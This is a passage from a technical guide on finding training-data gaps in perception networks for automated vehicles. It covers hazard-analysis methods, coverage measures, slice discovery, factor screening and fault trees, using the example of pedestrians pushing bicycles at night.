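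To apply the method, the team first describes a scenario, including the type of road, the function's goal and the hazards already identified. For each piece of information the function uses, the team then records the deviation, the hazard, the consequences on different roads, the causes and any resulting safety requirements. In a lane-centring function, for example, applying the guide word "as well as" to the drivable area means the system treats some adjoining surface as road. The car may then drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway, or onto a cycle lane or pavement in a town.

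Molloy and McDermid point out that similar malfunctions have reached vehicles on the road, including a Tesla that misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light, so competent engineers cannot be assumed to catch such problems anyway. They also defend including rows that look trivial. For example, "reverse" applied to the distance of a vehicle ahead gives a negative distance, which is impossible for a forward-facing sensor, so the system should reject it. In an earlier analysis, they had encountered a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

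The method is weaker at identifying causes. Every lane-centring row lists "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a possible cause, which would cover data gaps but is too general to show a team what conditions to look for in a dataset. The two kinds of HAZOP therefore work best together. Teams can use the York guide words to identify a failure mode, such as intermittent detection, and the study of the scene to identify the condition, such as a person pushing a bicycle on an unlit road.

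### Looking for omissions in the pipeline

The second list starts from the developers' work. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) divides the analysis into much the same levels as DeepSTPA, which was published a year later: the system's ordinary components and data flows, the stages of the machine learning lifecycle (such as data collection and labelling), and the layers inside the network. At each level, the team divides the subject into *nodes* and applies guide words to them.

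Some guide words need new meanings. In a chemical plant, "less" might mean too little water, while at the lifecycle level it means a smaller amount of data. "Part of" means an incomplete structure, definition or setting. The researchers add words such as "wrong", "invalid", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). They call a problem at the lower two levels a *latent hazard*, because it cannot cause an accident until it affects the physical system.

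The method's worked example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. At the labelling node, the deviation "wrong label" leads to the latent hazard "low prediction accuracy". The cause is human error, and one remedy is a plausibility check on the labels. In the published excerpt, the only deviation under data collection is an attack that contaminates the data, but the same guide words can also reveal unintentional omissions. Applying "less" to the number of night-time images, or "part of" to the definition of a pedestrian, would lead the two-channel vehicle's team to ask about people pushing bicycles in the dark.

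The team must also connect the three levels. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for causal links where the same guide word appears at two levels, but they concede that experts may choose different words for the same cause. Qi and colleagues also assume that problems are easier to fix at higher levels, so a team can stop before examining the network's layers if it has already dealt with every hazard. Stopping there is sensible for data gaps, because examining the layers would not reveal which images were never collected.

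In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues apply FMEA to the pipeline instead. Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, published the method in 2025 with a template that teams can adapt. The method builds on *process FMEA*, which manufacturers use to examine each step of production. Here the product is a trained model, and the eleven steps run from requesting data through collection, training and deployment to analysing feedback from use. For each step, the template lists failures, possible causes and established remedies.

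The template separates requesting data from collecting it, which helps trace a gap. The developers may never have requested images of a condition, or they may have requested them but their recording vehicles never encountered it. The first problem requires better requests, made with advice from domain experts, and the second requires deliberate collection of rare cases. Late collection is a third possible cause, since images from one season can be out of date by the next.

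### One row of the ML FMEA

The following row is for the two-channel vehicle and covers pedestrians pushing wheeled objects at night. In a process FMEA, the failure mode is a failure of the step under study, so the network's missed detection is listed as an effect.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pipeline step | Collect data |
| Failure mode | Collection contains no night-time pedestrians pushing bicycles, prams or trolleys |
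| Cause | Recording vehicles drove mainly by day, and the request listed "pedestrians" and "cyclists" but nobody pushing a bicycle |
| Effect on the network | Camera network misses the person or changes the class from frame to frame |
| Effect on the vehicle | Late braking or none, if the lidar network also gives no usable report |
| Current control | Accuracy test on images set aside from the same collection |
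| Detection | Poor with the current control; better with a count of such people by time of day and a staged test with a dummy at night |
| Severity | 10 |
| Occurrence | Unknown |
| Action | Count existing examples, collect more and repeat the test |

The current control is weak because the test images come from the same daytime drives as the training images, so the network can score well on a test that also lacks the missing condition. Schmitt and colleagues list unrepresentative or derivative test data as failures of the validation step and recommend an independent dataset. That dataset helps here only if someone requests pedestrians with wheeled objects at night, because a second team that drives by day will leave the same gap.

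The template makes it harder to skip a step, but its practical benefit is still unproven because Schmitt and colleagues leave a demonstration on a real project to future work. The template's entry on incomplete collection lists no specific conditions, so a team that has not thought to list people pushing bicycles could mark the remedy "diverse and representative sampling" as done without collecting any examples of them.

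### Scores when the occurrence is unknown

Process FMEA ranks rows by a *risk priority number*, the product of three ratings:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Teams commonly rate each factor from 1 to 10, where a high detection score means existing checks are unlikely to reveal the problem. Schmitt and colleagues use these columns unchanged.

Suppose the team gives the row above, about missing pedestrians, a severity of 10 and a detection score of 8. Its risk priority number is then 80 if the occurrence score is 1 and 800 if it is 10. Another row, about wrong labels, has known ratings of 8, 5 and 6, which give 240. The missing pedestrians rank higher than the wrong labels if their occurrence score is 4 or more and lower if it is 1 or 2, but the team does not know that score.

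The meaning of "occurrence" is also unclear here. In a factory that drills thousands of holes, it is the rate at which drilling goes wrong, which can be calculated from production records. A team assembles a training set only once or a few times, and a given set either contains the pedestrians or does not. For the vehicle's safety, the relevant rates are how often it meets these pedestrians and how often the network fails when it does. If the team can say only that these pedestrians make up between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters, and that the network misses between 5% and 90% of them, the product of the two rates could vary by a factor of 1,800, which a single rating from 1 to 10 would not show.

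For a data gap, a lack of failure reports may only reflect the lack of data. If the team enters an occurrence rating of 1 because it has no reports, the conditions it knows least about would end up at the bottom of the ranking. It is better to leave the occurrence rating open until the team has evidence for a number, and to rank such rows by severity and by whether any existing check could reveal the gap.

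### Common errors in the lists

Many entries are too vague to test. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) assesses five general weaknesses of the networks that automated vehicles use for perception. For poor generalisation, the hazard it lists is that the network fails to detect objects "in unseen conditions". This may be adequate for comparing broad weaknesses, which is the paper's purpose, but a tester cannot tell from it which images to collect or when the test is finished. "Low prediction accuracy" in the underwater example is also too vague.

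Even the CV-HAZOP entries proved too general. Zendel and colleagues explain in the follow-up that analysts could interpret the same entry in very different ways. They therefore discussed about 350 entries that might apply to stereo vision and wrote down what an image must show to satisfy each one. After they removed duplicates and extreme cases, 117 remained. For instance, "Medium is optically thicker than expected" became fog or haze that reduces visibility with distance. They advise revising such a list again after its first use, when misunderstandings become apparent.

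For the two-channel vehicle, a usable entry might be "an adult pushes a bicycle, pram or trolley across the vehicle's lane, 10 to 50 metres ahead, after dark and without street lighting". A team can count such scenes in a dataset and stage them on a test track. An entry this precise leaves out similar cases, so a network that passes the test may still miss a child pushing a scooter.

Guide words may also recover little beyond what the team already knows. Zendel and colleagues report that the words led them to interpretations they would otherwise hardly have found, but they did not compare their list with one made without guide words. Camera engineers may answer "other than" with lens flare and never think of a person on crutches. It helps if analysts work separately before they compare notes, and if the team includes people who know the road users concerned, such as mobility instructors.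 The team should also record whether each entry came from an accident, a test or a guide word. If nearly all the entries describe known incidents, the study has found little that is new. The separate lists are worth keeping because their overlap can later help estimate how much all the analysts missed.

A third error is to consider conditions only one at a time. CV-HAZOP starts each entry from one guide word and one parameter, but a person pushing a bicycle at night involves two deviations, one in the lighting and one in the person's outline. The network may handle each deviation alone but fail when they occur together. A list of 117 conditions has 6,786 pairs and 260,130 triples, too many for a team to discuss. To keep their tables manageable, Molloy and McDermid suggest choosing a suitably coarse level of analysis and skipping guide words that repeat earlier results, but neither step brings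 combinations into the analysis.

A team can cover every pair of values with far fewer scenes, because each scene contains several pairs. Take four parameters with three values each: light (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, snow), mobility (walking, using a wheelchair, pushing a bicycle) and place (crossing, open road, between parked cars). There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen scenes include every pair. Those nine scenes include only a third of the triples, so a wheelchair user on a snowy night may still be missing.

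### Lists drafted by language models

Language models can search combinations faster than a workshop can. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system that does this. One model receives descriptions of the environment, the system under test and its requirements, and writes test scenarios. A second model criticises them, the first revises them, and a simulator runs the revised scenarios. If the results show a weakness, for example because the system under test succeeds in at most 45 of 50 runs, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise it writes ones that differ from its recent attempts.

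The researchers tested the system on a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles in order while avoiding obstacles in a circular room. They compared it with two methods that placed tiles and obstacles at random, using 512 scenarios per method and 50 runs per scenario. The robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with one random method and 79.6% with the other, which used at least five obstacles. It succeeded less often in the language models' scenarios, yet its typical score was higher there than with the random methods. The language models' advantage was that they found a few very hard scenarios, where the robot scored extremely low, but most of their scenarios were not especially difficult.

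The system varied only the positions, sizes and numbers that the researchers had defined in advance, so it can find a dangerous combination of listed conditions but cannot add a new kind of condition. The small models, chosen to run on a laptop, also tended to repeat the same themes. According to the model's description of one of the hardest scenarios, the revision had cleared a corridor near the start and reduced crashes, yet the robot collided with obstacles 89 times in 50 runs. An analyst should therefore take the triggering condition from the layout and the results, not from the model's description.

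*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well language models fill in the rows of an automotive hazard analysis. Its benchmark contains 3,000 cases from industrial workshops, all about one malfunction, unintended drive force. Given a driving scenario, a model must describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, then assign the ISO 26262 ratings. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 1,000 of the cases. Another language model compared the written answers with those of certified engineers, and its scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 180 outputs.

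The models nearly always identified the people at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. For the chain of events leading to the hazard, the best score was only 0.200. The ratings were also poor. Wu and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common classes equally. The best result was 0.318 for exposure and 0.261 for the safety integrity level. A simple program with fixed rules reached 0.171 for the integrity level and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. When asked to reason step by step, the models wrongly labelled 41.0% of cases at levels A to C as QM, up from 14.9%.

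The models' descriptions often left out curves, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, which are details that a list of possible data gaps needs. In one example, the engineers described a collision on a downhill road, while the model's description had a straight road. The printed scenario does not mention the slope either, so some of the low scores may reflect details missing from the models' input. Newer models may also do better.

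A high score on SAFARI would not show that a model can find missing conditions, because the benchmark supplies the scenario. Wu and colleagues consider current models better suited to exploring hazards and drafting documents than to assessing risk on their own. For the two-channel vehicle, the human team should finish its own list before reading a model's suggestions, so that the typical pedestrians the model suggests do not narrow the team's thinking. Engineers can then rewrite the useful suggestions as precise conditions, restore the missing details of road, light and weather, and assign the ratings themselves.

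## Measuring where the training data fall short

To find data gaps, the analyst compares the list of conditions first with the training data and then with the networks' performance. For the first comparison, the analyst counts the training examples that meet each condition.

### Counting examples

The training labels for a pedestrian detector are usually boxes around each person, so they do not show how many people used wheelchairs. The team therefore adds labels for *factors*, which are properties of the scene that can vary, such as lighting, weather and mobility. Each factor has a few values, and the team divides continuous factors such as distance into ranges. It then counts the pedestrians with each value, and with each pair or triple of values, such as "night", "snow" and "wheelchair".

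With ten factors of four values each, the team has this many cells to fill:

| What the team counts | Calculation | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 × 4 | 40 |
| Pairs of values | 45 pairs of factors × 4² | 720 |
| Triples of values | 120 triples of factors × 4³ | 7,680 |
| Full combinations | 4¹⁰ | 1,048,576 |

Each labelled pedestrian counts toward 45 pair cells and 120 triple cells, but toward only one of the million full combinations. Putting 100 pedestrians in each full combination would take more than 100 million labelled pedestrians, even if they were spread evenly. Recordings from ordinary driving are very uneven, because most new ones show people walking in daylight, and the cells for those people are already full.

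Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define *t-way coverage* as the share of valid combinations of t values that appear in a dataset. If 684 of the 720 pairs appear, two-way coverage is 95%. Impossible combinations, such as snowfall inside a tunnel, do not count towards the total. A second measure compares two datasets:

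share of new combinations = combinations in the operating data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the operating data.

Suppose a month of driving near a hospital contains 500 different pairs, and 40 of them (8%) never occur in the training data. Those 40 pairs are the first candidates for data gaps.

*TestifAI* (2026) explains that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few interacting conditions. Teams that stop at pairs or triples rely on this assumption. Cody and colleagues cite evidence for it from conventional software, but it is less certain for neural networks, so the team should add any larger combination that its hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

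Coverage also counts a combination as covered once it appears in a single example. That is reasonable for testing conventional software, where a fault that depends on a combination of inputs normally shows up the first time the combination occurs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025), at Virginia Tech and the US standards institute NIST, point out that a learned model needs repeated examples, so a single one may have no effect on its behaviour. The team should therefore record how many examples each cell contains, not just whether it is empty. There is no general rule for how many are needed. In a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, Lanus and colleagues found that uneven counts sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and that adding more data did not always remove the effect.

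### Nearly complete coverage without fog

Any coverage figure depends on which labels the team has chosen. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) proposes measuring the quality of a test set, adding data where it falls short, and checking whether the component's measured performance drops, which would mean the new data have exposed a weakness. The team then repeats the process with another quality measure.

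Sahu and Carlan tried this on two networks. The first recognised stop signs in a German collection of traffic sign images and missed 3.33% of them. They then added artificial snow to the images, because the labels did not include snow, and the miss rate rose to 32.6%.

Sahu and Carlan trained the second network to mark railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams. They used 4,200 images for training and 1,000 others for testing. The network scored 57.68% on a measure of overlap between the areas it marked and the correct ones. The dataset contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7% coverage), but the only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to every test image, the score fell to 43.87%.

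The study shows that a nearly perfect coverage figure can leave out an important condition. It does not show that either network had a data gap, because fog and snow also hide part of the scene, and artificial weather may differ from real weather. Retraining on images with fog and snow would have helped separate these explanations.

### Situation coverage

*Situation coverage* applies the same kind of counting to the situations a vehicle meets. Proma, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle*, illustrate it with a vehicle that patrols a warehouse. They use four yes/no factors, which give 2⁴ = 16 situations. The factors are whether the vehicle is passing through a door, an obstacle blocks its path, a person is present, and another vehicle is present.

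For each situation, the researchers estimate the probability that the vehicle fails in the next step and the probability that it moves into each other situation. In their example, the probability of failure is 1% when nothing is nearby, 7% when a person is present and 7.6% when another vehicle is. A program then calculates the probability of eventually failing from any starting situation, which includes the chance that a vehicle in an empty aisle meets a person a moment later.

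Proma and colleagues drop from the final grid any situations that did not occur in testing, and they acknowledge that this may remove rare but critical ones. An analyst looking for data gaps should instead keep every empty cell inside the operating domain, because those cells are the gaps.

Grids soon become too large, and the usual ways of shrinking them have drawbacks. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 factors that can degrade a car's camera, such as a scratched lens or an unstable power supply. It sorts the factors into five groups and builds a separate grid for each, with 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 cells. That makes 252 cells in total, whereas a single grid for all 22 factors would have about 80 million. Each cell becomes a condition under which the detector must still meet its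 requirements. But no cell combines factors from different groups, such as lens scratches and low light. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

A team can also test the riskiest cells first. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) inserted five faults into the control software of a simulated drone that flies through mines. With ten runs per fault, randomly chosen situations revealed the fault in 12 of 50 runs, while situations that expert rules rated as high-risk, such as narrow, dark tunnels, revealed it in 48 of 50. However, these were coding faults, and a data gap can lie in a situation that experts consider easy. For example, a rule that prioritizes darkness and bad weather would rank a wheelchair user in clear daylight near the bottom, even if the training data contain few wheelchair users.

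### Why a count does not settle the matter

A network may handle a combination it has never seen and fail on one it has seen often. Cody and colleagues demonstrated both with handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape includes a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its position on a map that another network made by grouping similar images. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its factor values occurred in the training data.

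| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

Images with a new pair were harder at every angle, so coverage helped find difficult inputs. But at 15° the network still classified four in five of these images correctly. At 45° it misclassified half of the covered images because the four factors did not include rotation. The researchers found no correlation between coverage and error without the map.

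A count can also be high because many of the examples are nearly identical. At 10 frames per second, a wheelchair user who stays in view for 20 seconds produces 200 images. A dataset with 3,000 images of wheelchair users may therefore show only 15 people, perhaps all in the same car park on the same sunny day. The team should count separate people, places and recording days as well as images.

The analyst therefore needs to combine each count with a test result:

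| Test result | Few or no examples | Many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good | No gap at present; repeat the test after retraining | No sign of a gap |
| Poor | Probable data gap | Check for wrong labels, near-duplicates, poor visibility or a weak subgroup |
| None yet | Suspected gap | Unknown |

### Error rates by condition

A network's average performance can hide a group on which it performs poorly. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups among the pedestrians in several public datasets. Human labelling would have been too expensive, so they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label each pedestrian's age, clothing colour and other attributes. A search program then compared the network's error rates for every attribute and pair of attributes.

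On BDD100K, a set of American road scenes, a widely used detector missed about 5.7% of pedestrians overall but 22.1% of those in one group, which made up a seventh of the total. On the German Cityscapes dataset, another network's error rate was about 1.5% overall and 10.5% in its worst reported group. For both networks, the descriptions of weak groups often included skin colour, clothing colour and whether the person was partly hidden. The researchers had excluded pedestrians who appeared very small in the image, so distance alone is unlikely to explain these results. They caution that an attribute can correlate with errors without causing them.

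Automatic labels introduce errors of their own. In a dataset of railway scenes, CLIP was right about only 42% of the pedestrians it labelled as young. Wrong labels make the counts unreliable and also tend to hide weak groups. Suppose a detector misses 40% of wheelchair users and 5% of other pedestrians, and only 60% of the people labelled as wheelchair users really are. The miss rate for the labelled group is then

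0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.26.

The team sees 26% where the true figure is 40%. If it has checked a sample of labels by hand and knows the 60% and the 5%, it can calculate the true figure: (0.26 − 0.4 × 0.05) ÷ 0.6 = 0.40. This works only if the detector's errors do not depend on whether the label is right. Gannamaneni and colleagues use a more general version, based on 60 hand-checked images per attribute. They tested it on celebrity portraits, for which correct labels were available. For women wearing hats, the image classifier's true error rate was 69%. The estimate based on the automatic labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%.

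A search through many groups will also find some that look weak by chance. If a network were equally good in all 720 pair cells, testing each cell at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 36 false alarms on average. The team should therefore retest the worst groups on new images before it records a gap. Cells with few test images need particular care because their error rates have wide confidence bounds.

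### Groups that no label names

The methods above can find only weaknesses that the labels describe. Researchers call the wider search for groups of inputs with high error *slice discovery*. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) divides the methods into two families. Some cluster the failures by their similarity inside a neural network, then try to describe each cluster. Others label the images, then search for combinations of labels with many errors, as Gannamaneni and colleagues do.

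Clustering can reveal a weakness that nobody has thought of, but the team may not be able to tell what the images in a cluster have in common. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried three clustering methods on the celebrity portraits. One method's first group contained 64% of the classifier's misses, which made it too broad for developers to know which images to collect. For all three methods, the researchers had difficulty saying what distinguished the first group from the remaining images.

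Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, neither cluster failures nor search through combinations of labels. They describe possible weaknesses in ordinary language and test each description statistically. The researchers, who work at Apple, proceed as follows:

1. A language model suggests what might make the task difficult, such as "bicycle at night". It also derives further suggestions from descriptions of the dataset's images.
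2. A second model, which handles both images and text, scores how well each object fits each suggestion.
3. The method keeps a suggestion only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the score rises.

To test the method, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several networks on about 12,000 images and defined 21 groups of detection errors, such as dumpsters that look like trucks. The method produced 102 descriptions, about 74% of which matched one of the researchers' groups, and covered 90% of the groups. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of labels, 36% of which matched a group, and covered 71% of the groups. Relations, such as a bicycle partly behind a person, are hard to express by combining simple labels.

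This test measures how well a method rediscovers what experts already know. Before running it, Zhang and colleagues replaced all network errors outside the experts' groups with correct answers, so no method could get credit for finding a group the experts had missed.

They also used one finding to improve a detector. Its score for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 28.6 after further training on images with bicycles, and to 33.6 when that training gave more weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person. The training set was the same in both cases, so examples can be present in the data and still have too little influence on what the network learns.

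Slice discovery also depends on the images available for testing. The dataset had too few cars mostly hidden by trees for Zhang and colleagues to decide whether such cars were a weak group.

### Screening factors by experiment

When the data are too sparse, the team can stage the missing scenes on a test track. Staging also helps to separate causes. In recorded drives, snow and darkness often occur together because both are common in winter, so it is hard to tell which of them causes the misses. On the track, the team can vary them independently.

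*Factor screening* uses such experiments to find which factors have a substantial effect. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how it fits into the safety process for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams. Specialists list the possible factors and their ranges, choose a set of experiments and run them with dummy targets. They record the raw sensor data so they can replay the runs through later software versions.

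In the published example, a vehicle partly blocks the lane ahead, and the team wants to know what affects the distance at which one sensor channel detects it. Each of the four factors has a low and a high value:

| Factor | Low (−1) | High (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁: sideways offset of the other vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| x₂: angle of the other vehicle | 0° | 30° |
| x₃: speed of the approaching car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s |
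| x₄: rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h |

The team first changes one factor at a time. It measures the distance with all factors low, then with each factor high in turn while the others stay low. It does 20 runs at each of the five settings, 100 in total, and finds that offset and speed affect the distance but finds no effect of angle or rain.

The team then tries a *full factorial design*, which includes all 2⁴ = 16 combinations, with 6 runs each for a total of 96. They again find effects of offset and speed, but also an effect of angle and an interaction between angle and speed. The estimates are about a third more precise, because every run now contributes to the estimate for every factor.

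Werling and colleagues generated the data from a formula, so the correct answer is known:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise.

The formula explains why the first design missed the angle. With offset low and the noise left out, it gives these values, in arbitrary units:

| | Angle 0° | Angle 30° |
|---|---|---|
| Low speed | −1 | −1 |
| High speed | 9 | 1 |

The angle lowers the result by 8 at high speed but makes no difference at low speed. The first design never combined a high speed with a large angle, so repeating its five settings would not have revealed this effect. The numbers are invented and are not evidence about real sensors, but a pedestrian detector could behave in the same way. It might recognise wheelchair users by day and people walking at night, but miss wheelchair users at night.

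Testing every combination of ten factors would require 1,024 settings, even with only two values per factor. Werling and colleagues recommend designs that test only some of the combinations, on the principle that a few factors and simple interactions usually account for most of the effect. Stopping at pairs or triples relies on the same assumption and carries the same risk. A design with only two values per factor can also miss a weakness in the middle of a range, for example at dusk if the team tests only noon and midnight.

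Werling and colleagues make an exception for factors that weakly affect several redundant channels. The team should keep these factors, because a small effect on all channels at once may matter more for the overall risk than a larger effect on one. For the two-channel vehicle, the team should therefore record camera and lidar data in the same runs and compare how the two networks respond to each crossing.

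### What to record for each gap

Before adding a gap to a fault tree, the analyst needs a record of the condition, the evidence, and the affected output and channels. The following record uses invented figures and continues the example of people who push wheeled objects at night.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | An adult pushes a bicycle, pram or trolley across the vehicle's lane, 10 to 50 metres ahead, after dark and without street lighting |
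| Evidence from the data | 240 training images, which show 6 people on 2 nights |
| Evidence from tests | Camera network missed the dummy for five or more frames in a row in 9 of 30 staged crossings, against 1 of 30 without a wheeled object |
| Affected output | No report of a person, or a class that changes from frame to frame |
| Affected channels | Camera: yes. Lidar: missed the dummy in 3 of 30 crossings, 2 of which the camera network also missed |
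| Status | Probable gap; retraining with new recordings to follow |

The comparison without a wheeled object shows that darkness alone does not explain the misses. The output should be one the team has already traced to a vehicle hazard; otherwise the team cannot place the gap in the tree.

If the team has a count but no test result, the status is "suspected", and the gap stays on the list. If nobody has tested a channel, such as the lidar network, under the condition, its entry should read "unknown", because whoever builds the tree could take a blank to mean that the channel works.

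## Building a fault tree with data-gap events

A fault tree combines the recorded data gaps with whatever else has to go wrong before the vehicle fails to brake.

### From the top event down to the networks

The analyst starts from the top event and asks at each level what would be enough to cause the event above.

1. *Define the top event.* "The vehicle does not brake for a pedestrian in its path" leaves open how late is too late, so the analyst adds "early enough to avoid hitting the person".
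2. *Separate the command from the brakes.* Under an OR gate, either the brakes receive no timely command, or they receive one and do not respond. The second branch contains hydraulics and wiring, and the analyst develops it as for any car.
3. *Separate the reports from their use.* The command is missing if neither channel gives a usable report, or if the braking software receives a usable report and does not act on it. A report is usable if it places a person in the path, at roughly the right position, while there is still time to stop.
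4. *Separate each sensor from its network.* A channel gives no usable report if its sensor fails, or if the sensor works but the network misses the person.

An analyst could stop here and enter "camera network wrong" and "lidar network wrong" as basic events. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on systems that use machine learning, recommends this because engineers can rarely say precisely why a model failed, and it advises them to add safeguards instead. In its example, a train door traps a passenger if the vision model misses the person and the door's pressure sensor also fails, or if an operator overrides both.

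The advice suits the train door, because a passenger who looks unusual on camera still presses on the door like anyone else. Two trained networks are more likely to fail together. The same chapter warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, and that an obstacle detector with 99.99% accuracy might still consistently miss wheelchair users. If the tree contains only "camera network wrong" and "lidar network wrong", it does not show that one pedestrian may cause both events. Developers cannot act on either event, because neither specifies a condition for which they could collect data.

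A similar problem arises when a person checks the model's output. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) includes a fault tree for a patient who receives the wrong treatment. Its machine learning branch divides only into problems with the input and problems with the model. An AND gate joins this branch to the event that the physicians do not notice the error, so careful physicians can make up for an unreliable model. But if the training images lacked a rare kind of tumour, the physicians may seldom have seen one either. A tree that names no kinds of tumour cannot show this weakness.

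An undivided event is enough to set a target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system in which a learned component must recognise a particular sign. The fault tree divides the component's malfunction into false confirmations and missed signs, and assigns probability budgets to its events. In the paper, the malfunction represents insufficient performance, not a random hardware failure. Developers learn from such a budget how often the component is allowed to fail, but not where to look for the failures.

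### A condition and a failure under it

A data-gap failure occurs only when the vehicle meets the condition and the network fails under it, so the analyst joins the two events with an AND gate.

The condition "person pushing a pram" belongs in the fault tree because the failure cannot happen without it, even though pushing a pram is normal and not a fault. *Planning for Mistakes* likewise includes "person in door" in a cut set, next to a defective camera and a failed pressure sensor.

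For the two-channel vehicle, the analyst sorts all pedestrian encounters into three conditions:

- A, ordinary encounters: the team has listed the condition, has enough training examples of it and has found no gap in tests.
- B, the known gap: a pedestrian pushes a wheeled object at night.
- C, unlisted conditions: everything else in the operating domain.

A full analysis would give each known gap its own letter. The conditions must be mutually exclusive so that each encounter counts only once. If someone pushes a pram at night and the scene also contains something the team never considered, the encounter counts only under C.

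If the team defines A as "everything except B", the unlisted conditions fall into A, and the team will treat them as if it had tested them.

B should be broader than the scene on the test track. The gap record specified a road without street lighting. If B used that wording, a person pushing a bicycle along a lit road at night would fall under C at best and A at worst. The staged crossings are a sample of B, so the team should note which parts of B it has not tested.

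C stays in the tree as an *undeveloped event*, one that the analyst does not break down further for lack of information. Its standard symbol is a diamond. Adee argues in a thesis on triggering conditions that developers of highly automated vehicles can never completely disregard what they know nothing about, because the vehicles operate in an open environment. C is as uninformative as "network wrong", but it covers only what the team has not identified. When the team discovers a new condition, it moves that condition from C to a separate branch.

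### Deriving the cut sets

Let K stand for a miss by the camera network and L for a miss by the lidar network, with a subscript for the condition. Each network can miss a person under any of the three conditions:

camera network misses = (A AND K<sub>A</sub>) OR (B AND K<sub>B</sub>) OR (C AND K<sub>C</sub>)

lidar network misses = (A AND L<sub>A</sub>) OR (B AND L<sub>B</sub>) OR (C AND L<sub>C</sub>)

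The vehicle overlooks the pedestrian if both lines are true. Pairing each term of the first line with each term of the second gives nine combinations. Six of them mix two conditions, such as A, K<sub>A</sub>, B and L<sub>B</sub>. They would require one encounter to be both ordinary and in the gap, so the analyst deletes them. In the other three, the same condition appears twice, and "B AND B" is simply B. The minimal cut sets are therefore:

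- {A, camera miss, lidar miss}
- {B, camera miss, lidar miss}
- {C, camera miss, lidar miss}

Each set includes only misses that occur under its condition. The analyst can also draw this result directly as an OR gate above three AND gates, each with three inputs.

The second set shows that when the camera network misses people with wheeled objects, only the lidar network protects them. In the invented test record, both networks missed the dummy in 2 of 30 crossings, so this cut set has already occurred twice on the test track. Sensor faults from step 4 add sets such as {cracked camera lens, B, lidar miss}. With a cracked lens, the vehicle depends entirely on the lidar network, so a lidar weakness that the camera used to cover becomes dangerous.

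### Two copies of one condition

Suppose the camera team and the lidar team draw their branches separately. Each adds an event called "pedestrian pushes a wheeled object at night", and the analysis software stores them as two events, B₁ and B₂, because nothing marks them as the same. The second cut set becomes {B₁, camera miss, B₂, lidar miss}. The six impossible combinations also remain, including one in which the same pedestrian is ordinary in the camera branch but pushes a pram in the lidar branch.

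The error can make the calculated probability far too low. Carlson (2024), in *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems*, uses the usual formula for an AND gate, which multiplies the input probabilities. Suppose pedestrians in group B make up 1 in 1,000 encounters, and both networks miss everyone in B and nobody else. The vehicle then overlooks 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the tree contains two copies of B, the formula gives 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million.

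In general, the nine cut sets of the faulty tree add up to the camera network's average miss rate multiplied by the lidar network's average miss rate. The analyst would have got the same number from a tree with one event per network, like the one for the two cooling pumps, so the extra branches only make the tree look more thorough. A reviewer can find the mistake by searching for scene conditions that appear under more than one channel and checking that each has a single identifier.

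Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, analyse a freight train with two detection channels, one using conventional image processing and the other a neural network. The train assumes an obstacle is present as soon as either channel reports one. Their fault tree has a separate branch for simultaneous channel faults, caused either by both sensors or by both *perceptors*, the programs that interpret the images. They attribute undetected perceptor faults partly to certain types of obstacle that a perceptor still fails to detect, and propose a statistical test to show that the two channels fail independently.

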